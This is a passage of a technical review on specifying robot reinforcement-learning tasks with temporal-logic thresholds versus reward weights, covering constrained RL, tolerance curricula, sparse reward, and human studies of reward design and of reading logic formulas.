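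*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a problem that no fixed weights can solve. A robot moves between places R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it can go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

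Suppose the designer instead pays 1 for each step in R₀, w₁ for each step in R₁ and w₂ for each step in R₂.

- If w₁ and w₂ differ, the robot has no reason to keep visiting the one that pays less.
- If they are equal and below 1, the robot returns to R₀ at every second step, which leaves only half its time for R₁ and R₂ together.
- If they are equal and above 1, it settles in R₁ or R₂ and stays there.
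- If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adjusting the weights while the robot runs. A weight rises when the robot has spent too little time in the corresponding place and falls when it has spent more than enough. The policy receives the current weights as extra inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, the robot's long-run behavior meets every bound with probability 1. The designer still has to choose the one-third targets, but not the weights.

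*ReLOAD* (2023) gives a more general reason why the multipliers do not usually work as fixed weights. The best policy under constraints may have to be stochastic, whereas a single fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy. The exception is when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest attainable value, because one reward then dominates and the constrained and fixed-weight problems have nearly the same solution.

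These results concern averages, but a temporal-logic threshold usually applies to each run. In the running example, a robot that drives at full speed in 90% of runs and stays put in the other 10% has an average top speed of 1.8 m/s and an average closest distance of 5 cm. A robot that always drives at 1.8 m/s has the same averages. The first robot therefore satisfies a 1.8 m/s bound on average top speed, even though it exceeds 1.8 m/s in 90% of runs. To preserve the formula's meaning, the designer has to bound the probability of a violation instead of the average top speed.

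### Why tight thresholds make reward rare

Comparing optimal policies does not show how hard they are to find. When the reward depends only on labels, tightening a threshold shrinks the set of rewarded states, so random exploration reaches them less often. If this is the only reward, making it ten times larger does not help the learner find it sooner.

In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026), an agent randomly moving a simulated arm that could use its full workspace reached a 2 cm target in about 0.1% of episodes, and its rate for a 1 cm target rounded to zero. Halving a sphere's radius divides its volume by eight, so the success rate should fall roughly eightfold.

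The effect compounds in tasks with several steps. If random exploration has an independent 10% chance of reaching each of three circular regions in a plane, it completes the sequence once in 1,000 attempts. Halving every radius cuts each chance to about 2.5% and the chance of completing the sequence to about 1 in 64,000.

Hindsight experience replay, which Olivieri and colleagues used for their parking tasks, eases the problem because a run replayed with a new goal can succeed even at a very tight tolerance. In *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a simulated point had to reach goals in an 18 by 18 square. Replay improved the final success rate most when all training used a tolerance of 0.05, which makes the target about 1/41,000 of the square's area. Replay did not help the curriculum method CURROT, perhaps because it already dealt with the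 shortage of reward.

### Rewarding steps through the automaton

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) addresses sparse reward in tasks that continue forever. In its FlatWorld environment, a point moves in a plane and must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding a blue one. Under a standard reward, the agent receives a reward only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, after the agent has visited all three target regions. The environment also gives small bonuses for visiting other places, and the agent can learn to collect those instead of completing the task.

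Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, works as follows:

1. Software lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and the cycles that lead from one accepting state to the next.
2. The agent records a run. For each path or cycle with n transitions, the algorithm works out what the run would have earned at 1/n per completed transition, counting each transition once until the next accepting state.
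3. It keeps the path or cycle with the highest total and pays those rewards.

For a run that visits red and then green, the path "red, green, yellow" gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The path "red, then yellow and green at once" gives only 1/2, so the algorithm uses the first. Shah and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes this reward satisfies the formula with close to the highest achievable probability, if there is a limit on how long failing runs can keep reaching accepting states.

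This version uses only labels. It shortens the sequence the agent must complete before earning something, but each region is as hard to hit as before. For harder continuous environments, Shah and colleagues therefore added margins. The agent earns reward for increasing the margin of the next transition's condition, divided by the margin's range and by the number of transitions. (Their printed formula pays only when a transition occurs, but their explanation and worked example also reward the approach.)

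Shah and colleagues note that the reward works best when the propositions' margins have similar scales. In their experiments, every margin was the negative distance to an object, so mismatched units were not a problem.

The table shows how often, on average, the trained policies reached an accepting state in an extended run. In Zones, a robot must keep visiting four colored regions, and in Buttons it must keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles.

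| Reward for the formula | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER, with margins in Zones and Buttons | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Accepting states only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Accepting states only, no other reward in training | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Robustness of the whole formula | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The FlatWorld result shows that rewarding transitions can help without margins. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER used both transition rewards and margins, and Shah and colleagues did not test them separately. The failure of robustness is less surprising, because its value for a finite run is weak evidence about a task that never ends.

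They did vary a weight, λ, which multiplies the formula's reward before adding the bonuses. In FlatWorld, the policy averaged 0 visits to an accepting state with λ at 100 or 200, but 2.0 visits at 300 and 2.1 at 400. Bonus reward fell from 69.6 at λ = 200 to 37.2 at 300 and 34.3 at 400. This resembles the jump in the running example's weighted sum. It also fits their proof that, if satisfying the formula is better than not satisfying it by some minimum amount, every λ above a certain value gives a policy that satisfies it as well as possible. They still had to search for a large enough λ, and they chose 400, 200 and 100 for CyclER in the three environments.

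### Varying the tolerance during training

To measure the effect of a threshold, an experiment should train separate policies at several tolerances, keep everything else fixed, and report success rate, training time and final precision. Such experiments are scarce. Goal-reaching research often uses the same distance threshold both to give rewards and to test for success, as *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) did. If a policy then succeeds more often at a looser tolerance, it may have learned better or may only have faced an easier test.

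An early study separated the two. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its tip to a target in a plane. The reward was 0 within a distance ε of the target and −1 elsewhere. They tested every agent at ε = 0.02 but trained them in three ways:

- always at 0.02;
- at a tolerance drawn at random from 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in each episode;
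- mostly at whichever of these tolerances the agent's success rate was changing fastest.

Over 10 runs, random tolerances gave clearly better and less variable results than constant training at 0.02, even though only about a quarter of the episodes used that tolerance. Choosing tolerances adaptively did better still, with mostly looser tolerances for roughly the first 150,000 steps and almost entirely 0.02 by the end. Fournier and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from the easier rewards and generalized to stricter ones. A target with ε = 0.05 has about six times the area of one with ε = 0.02, and any movement that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the looser one.

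The best tolerance for training can therefore differ from the tolerance that defines the task. In another case, Kazemi and Soudjani's cart learned to reach a wide target region before the true one. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) applied the idea to a robot arm, with a function that automatically tightened the required precision during training.

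Researchers training robot hands still use such schedules. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), DexPBT tightens its tolerance from 0.075 to 0.01, by 10% at a time, once the hand has achieved three successes. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) starts with tolerances of 2 cm and 0.4 radians and tightens both while the policy completes more than half of its goals.

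Designers use weights in the same way. The survey describes RotateIt, which sets the weight of a rotation penalty to zero at first and increases its size during training, because the full penalty from the start would teach the hand merely to hold the object still. Both kinds of schedule are arguably hand-tuned. Even Fournier and colleagues' adaptive method had a parameter for how strongly to favor some tolerances, and they tried values from 0 to 8 before choosing 4. But unlike a weight schedule, a tolerance schedule can end at the value the task requires.

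*EigenDEXplore* (2026) gives some idea of how tightening a tolerance affects performance. It compares ways of controlling a simulated arm and hand that must move tools through a series of target poses. With a fixed tolerance of 6 cm and 50 degrees, its main method averaged 10.6 consecutive successes after 9 billion frames of training, against 7.9 for ordinary joint control. Training then continued to 60 billion frames as the tolerance tightened toward 1 cm and 8 degrees, which took about a week per run. The main method ended at 14.1 and joint control at 4.9, while a third method lost its early advantage. These figures don't isolate the effect of the tolerance, because training time also changed. The longer training also used only one run per method.

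*Generating Realistic Arm Movements in Reinforcement Learning* (Charaja, Wochner and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled sweep. Charaja and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated human arm with six muscles, using a separate agent for each of four tolerances (10.5, 4.5, 2.1 and 1.02 cm). They repeated this for 12 combinations of noise, reward terms and requirements at the target, which made 48 agents. Tighter tolerances generally produced movements that sped up and slowed down more smoothly, as human movements do. All four of their measures concern how human the movements look, so the experiment does not show how success rate, training time or final precision depends on the tolerance.

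### Changing the tolerance after training

More often, researchers train a policy once and recalculate its success rate at other tolerances. This shows how much the reported score depends on the threshold, but the policy's behavior stays the same. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) does this for a simulated hand that turns and moves an object, with and without a curriculum that adapts target difficulty. Weihing and Eivazi do it for a simple controller that sends the arm straight to joint angles known to reach the target.

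| Policy | Tighter tolerance | Success | Looser tolerance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, trained with curriculum | 10° and 10 mm | 59.5% | 20° and 20 mm | 77.0% |
| Hand, trained without curriculum | 10° and 10 mm | 6.2% | 20° and 20 mm | 18.8% |
| Arm sent to known joint angles | 1 cm | 36.9% | 2 cm | 51.0% |

The arm's average final distance was 3.3 cm in both cases, so its movement had not become more precise. For the hand, doubling the tolerance tripled the weaker policy's success rate but increased the stronger policy's by less than a third.

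Some results barely depend on the threshold. In *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether a robot first touches the object it was told to use, raising the contact threshold from 0.1 to 1 newton changed the rates in gripper tasks by at most 8.6 percentage points. In *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), success at reaching was 100% at every tolerance from 1 to 4 cm, while success at picking up objects varied between 70% and 100%.

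In other tasks, moving a threshold by a few millimeters can change how policies compare. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) measured robustness on tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. In one task, the robot must put two mugs on two plates, with each mug's center less than 30 mm from the center of its plate. One policy succeeded in all 50 runs and another in 45. All five failures missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, and both mugs were resting on their plates. Counting these runs as successes removes the difference between the policies' success rates.

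A threshold can also be too strict to show whether a method helps. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) varied the tolerance on a robot hand's position in two tasks. At 1 cm, the baseline model succeeded in only 0.7% of trials in one task and 4.7% in the other, so the results could not show an improvement from the new training method. In the second task, though, a tolerance above 2 cm would have accepted too many states that did not match the goal. Researchers can avoid relying on a single tolerance by plotting success against tolerance, as *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) does for Reacher and for FetchSlide, in which a robot arm slides a puck to a target. Its main results use tolerances of 10 degrees and 3 cm, respectively.

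### Stopping at the boundary

A policy rewarded only for satisfying a formula gains nothing from satisfying it by a larger margin. If there is also a small penalty for moving, the best policy stops just inside the threshold. In the running example, suppose a satisfying run earns a reward of 1, minus a small effort penalty that grows with u. The best u is then just above 0.6. Tightening the distance threshold from 0.2 to 0.15 m raises it to just above 0.7, while halving the effort penalty doesn't change it. This is again the epsilon-constraint method, with effort as the objective and a bound on distance.

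Noise makes it useful for the policy to aim closer than the threshold. If the closest distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a robot that aims for exactly 20 cm meets the requirement half the time, while one that aims for 16 cm meets it about 98% of the time. Aiming closer still adds little to the satisfaction probability, and even a small penalty on effort can outweigh that gain.

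Time pressure can also lead a policy to do no more than satisfy the predicate. Charaja and colleagues' agents lost reward at every step until the hand met the requirement at the target. When the requirement concerned position alone, the hand never slowed below 10% of its peak speed, even with weighted penalties for effort, jerk and mechanical work in the reward. Requiring a speed below 20 cm/s at the target made the agents slow down. The threshold therefore produced slowing that these weights had not, although Charaja and colleagues used only one setting of the weights for the comparison.

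Sparse reward does not always have this effect. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used two real robot arms to compare policies trained to reach a target in minimum time with policies trained on a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on target longer.

The usual success test would miss such differences. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a run as successful if the condition holds at any time step, and describes this as common practice. Weihing and Eivazi also require only one contact with the target, provided the arm does not collide with anything. Two of their control schemes succeeded in about 96% of episodes, but one left the target about 22 times per episode and the other almost never left it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a policy continue for one second after each of 47 successes in the two-mug task, and the goal condition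 held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one run the gripper was still holding the mug at the moment of success and then lifted it off the plate.

Sampling can also cause the opposite error and miss a real crossing. The earlier robot covers 5 cm between readings. If it passes straight through the center of a target with a radius of 5 cm, at least one reading falls inside. If the radius is 1 cm, only 2 cm of its path lies inside, so the chance of a reading there is 40%. Tightening the threshold therefore reduces both the number of crossings and the share of them that earn a reward.

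When a monitor misses a crossing of a safety limit, it misses a violation, and this is most likely when the policy operates close to the limit. Some of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's otherwise successful runs had contact forces above 280 newtons for a single control step, which a slower monitor could easily have missed. More frequent readings or a stricter threshold would reduce this risk. If the robot does not stay at the goal, the designer can change the formula to "at the goal for a full second", without a tighter tolerance or a new weight.

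## Are thresholds easier to choose and check than weights?

Temporal logic could save work if people set thresholds more accurately than weights, or spot mistakes in them more easily, even if thresholds involve trade-offs as weights do. For example, an engineer may know what temperature a reactor must stay below without knowing what coefficient to give overheating in a reward function.

Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, make this claim for industrial control. They present a goal language, part of Microsoft's Inkling programming language, in which the user never writes a reward. They write that users "just need to know what they want to achieve". Each goal has a verb (reach, drive, avoid, minimize or maximize), a measured quantity and a range. "Drive" means to get into the range quickly and then stay there as much as possible.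 The user of a robot that balances a ball on a plate can ask it to drive the ball to within 5 mm of the center and to avoid the edge.

Software translates the goals into a temporal-logic formula and an automaton, and computes a reward from the margins. This step needs further numbers, which the user doesn't see:

- The software divides each margin by the range of that quantity, which it estimates by sampling the environment.
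- Margins grow twice as steeply inside a target range as outside it.
- The reward for each step stays between −2 and 2.
- An episode that ends early earns 2 for each remaining step if it succeeded, and loses 2 for each if it failed.

Zhao and Campos chose the doubled slope and the limit of 2 by experiment, and report that 2 works best for most practical problems. They have therefore done some of the tuning already, which saves users work as long as the same settings suit new tasks.

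Zhao and Campos's experiments included a robot that had to center a ball, a tank that had to fill to a set level, a factory and a chemical reactor. In one ball task, the robot had to bring the ball within 11.25 mm of the center. Goal satisfaction reached 100% after 90,000 interactions with the environment, and the ball kept getting closer after that. They claim "great ease of use", but they ran no user tests and trained no controller on a hand-written reward for comparison.

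Goal satisfaction is also a lenient measure. For a "drive" goal, it is 1 minus the product of the share of steps outside the range and the distance from the range, measured as a fraction of the largest distance observed. A ball that spends half the episode outside the range, at a tenth of the largest distance, still scores 0.95. The overall score averages all the goals with equal weight.

### People writing rewards

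There is better evidence that people have trouble with weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports researchers' accounts of how they designed the rewards in 8 publications. All 8 rewards started as a weighted sum, and the researchers adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained policy was satisfactory.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning design a reward. Most were graduate students, and each session lasted an hour. The agent was on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and had to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward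 for each of four states: both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each participant's reward and checked whether it was also best for the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 passed for every layout.

One participant's reward function gave the agent 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward was to stay at the water, where the agent was hungry but not thirsty and received about 0.5 per step. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk to the food could take 9 steps, and the agent would get there without becoming thirsty only about 39% of the time.

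Booth and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to how participants thought about rewards. Most (83%) rated how good each situation was without working out how the rewards would add up over a run. Every available algorithm could learn from a simpler reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. Designers given a true-or-false measure of success may therefore still add weights to it.

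The study doesn't show that the same people would have chosen good thresholds. Hunger and thirst were already true-or-false variables, so nobody had to choose a threshold for either. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that for many tasks even the true measure of success is hard to specify.

### People reading and writing formulas

Supporters of logical specifications often say that people can read them. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, says that signal temporal logic suits interpretable models because it is easy to convert into natural language. When Siu, Leahy and Mann looked for evidence for such claims in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), they found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

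They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

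Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. Participants were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety review. Showing the specification in English or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no detectable difference to accuracy. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

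Siu and colleagues caution that the task was new to the participants and that their figures don't directly predict how well people would validate real robots. Participants also had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, which is harder than judging whether one recorded run meets a requirement.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, separately tested how well people write and read formulas in linear temporal logic, using statements about a panel of colored lights or the features of a locomotive. When participants translated English into formulas, 47% of the answers were wrong in each of two groups of students, and 28% were wrong among 29 researchers. For translating formulas into English, the error rates were 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

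*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on five more groups. The first three groups in the table worked mainly with the finite-trace version, LTLf. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the comparison between tasks is more reliable than the comparison between groups.

| Group | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when checking one trace |
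|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 people from an LTLf symposium and possibly their colleagues | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture on temporal logic | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 students from the same course, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Every group made the most mistakes when writing formulas and the fewest when checking a single trace. This supports part of the claim for logic, since people can judge a single trace fairly well once they have a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) relies on similar judgments, with the user labeling traces and answering questions in natural language while an algorithm works out the formula.

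### Errors in operators and errors in numbers

The propositions in both misconception studies were on/off features, such as a red light, so participants did not have to work with thresholds. Their mistakes mostly concerned the temporal operators. In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", which in the running example would mean writing "v below 1.8" instead of "always v below 1.8". Without an operator, the requirement applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts at rest satisfies it however fast it goes later.

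A wrong number can do just as much damage. If the software records distance in meters and the designer writes "eventually d below 20", the robot satisfies the requirement before it moves. Someone who knows temporal logic can spot a missing "always" by comparing the formula with the English requirement, but to see that 20 should be 0.2, they also need to know the software's units and how close the robot has to get.

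Training in logic therefore helps more with operators than with numbers. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor based on several years of this research, which also concentrates on operators. Siu and colleagues used signal temporal logic, whose predicates can contain numbers, but their participants judged finished specifications, and the accuracy figures do not separate misread numbers from misread operators. None of these studies asked participants to choose a threshold.

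### Requests without numbers

Researchers now train language models to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic, so that users don't have to write formulas. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a vehicle's transmission: over the next 21 time units, whenever the velocity exceeds 40, the engine speed must fall below 2500 RPM within four time units. The English requirement already contains both thresholds. The paper's other printed examples that compare a measured quantity with a limit also state the limit, and none uses a vague term such as "close to" or "slowly".

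Even so, copying the numbers is a common source of error. RESTL's formula accuracy, which counts token-level matches with a reference formula, was 68% and 60% on two sets of 2,000 test sentences. Fang and colleagues also counted errors in 100 formulas from each of several models.

| Model | Wrong or missing propositions | Wrong operators | Wrong numbers | Redundant parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with ordinary fine-tuning | 19 | 39 | 27 | 22 |
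| RESTL | 6 | 15 | 18 | 14 |

RESTL made 62% fewer operator errors than the fine-tuned model but only 33% fewer number errors, which became its most common kind of error. In one case, the input sentence gave times of 2 and 4 hours and the reference formula used 2 and 4, but the fine-tuned model converted them to minutes and wrote 120 and 240. Fang and colleagues present this output as an example of redundancy, though it also contains this change of units.

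Another of their examples shows how a formula can leave out a threshold. The sentence begins "if the rear radar detects an obstacle", and the reference formula represents this condition as a named signal that is either true or false. How near or large an object must be to count as an obstacle depends on the radar system and doesn't appear in the formula.

Every predicate needs a threshold, so a vague request can't become a complete formula until someone supplies a number. The translators in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) and *ReasonSTL* (2026) also have to produce predicates with thresholds. The *ReasonSTL* benchmark also has predicates for a signal rising or falling through a threshold. These could resolve an ambiguity that Greenman and colleagues found in "Blue will turn on", which can mean that the light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on. The writer still has to specify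 the threshold.

A translator given the word "slowly" could ask the user for a speed, leave the threshold open and fit it to demonstrations, or insert a plausible number. Inserting numbers is risky because they have to be compatible. Suppose the request in the running example is "get close to the target without going too fast". A translator might choose 10 cm and 1.5 m/s, which each look sensible and give a grammatically correct formula. But the distance requirement then needs u above 0.8 and the speed requirement needs u below 0.75, so no run can satisfy both.

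The usual accuracy scores compare the output with a reference formula. For a vague sentence, the number in that formula would be somebody's guess, so the scores would not show which number is right.

### What a fair comparison would need

A direct test would give two groups of people the same task in ordinary words and ask one group to set thresholds and the other to set weights. Researchers have already measured effort in a similar way. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared designing a reward for one environment at a time with designing it for all of them together, and recorded both the users' time and the resulting performance. To compare thresholds with weights fairly, a study would need the following:

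- **Equal tuning effort.** Both groups should get the same number of hours and training runs. The count should include scales, ranges and limits, such as the 2 in Inkling, even if the developers of a method set them beforehand.
- **Thresholds fixed before training.** Otherwise a designer can loosen a threshold until the policy passes.
- **An outcome that neither reward defines.** For a robot that inserts a part into a slot, this could be whether the part fits. If there is no physical test, the people who requested the task can rank recorded runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a person's preferences in this way to evaluate reward functions, but warns that the results may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.
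- **More than one learning algorithm.** Booth and colleagues found that one reward led to about 46 hunger-free steps per episode with the algorithm DDQN and almost none with another, A2C. A comparison using only one algorithm may therefore favor whichever reward happens to suit it.

The published comparisons fall short of these conditions in different ways.

| Comparison | Tuning | Outcome measure |
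|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulated arm | grid search over the coefficients of the weighted sum | robustness, which is also one of the rewards |
| Li and colleagues, toaster task | hand-tuned coefficients against hand-scaled margins | whether the toast went into the slot |
| Berducci and colleagues | two preset choices of weights for the weighted sums | share of runs that met the safety and target requirements in the hierarchical reward |
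| Qian and Mitsch | learning rate ten times higher for the benchmark's reward | training time, and violations of the monitor that supplies the penalty |
| Zhao and Campos | no competing reward | satisfaction of the goals that define the reward |

The toaster task has the most independent outcome, since neither reward tracked the toast itself, but both rewards relied on hand-set numbers.

It is harder to check whether researchers fixed their thresholds before training, because readers can't tell from a published threshold how many others the researchers tried. Zhao and Campos, for example, do not explain how they chose 5 mm for the ball. Reporting on rewards has similar gaps. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.
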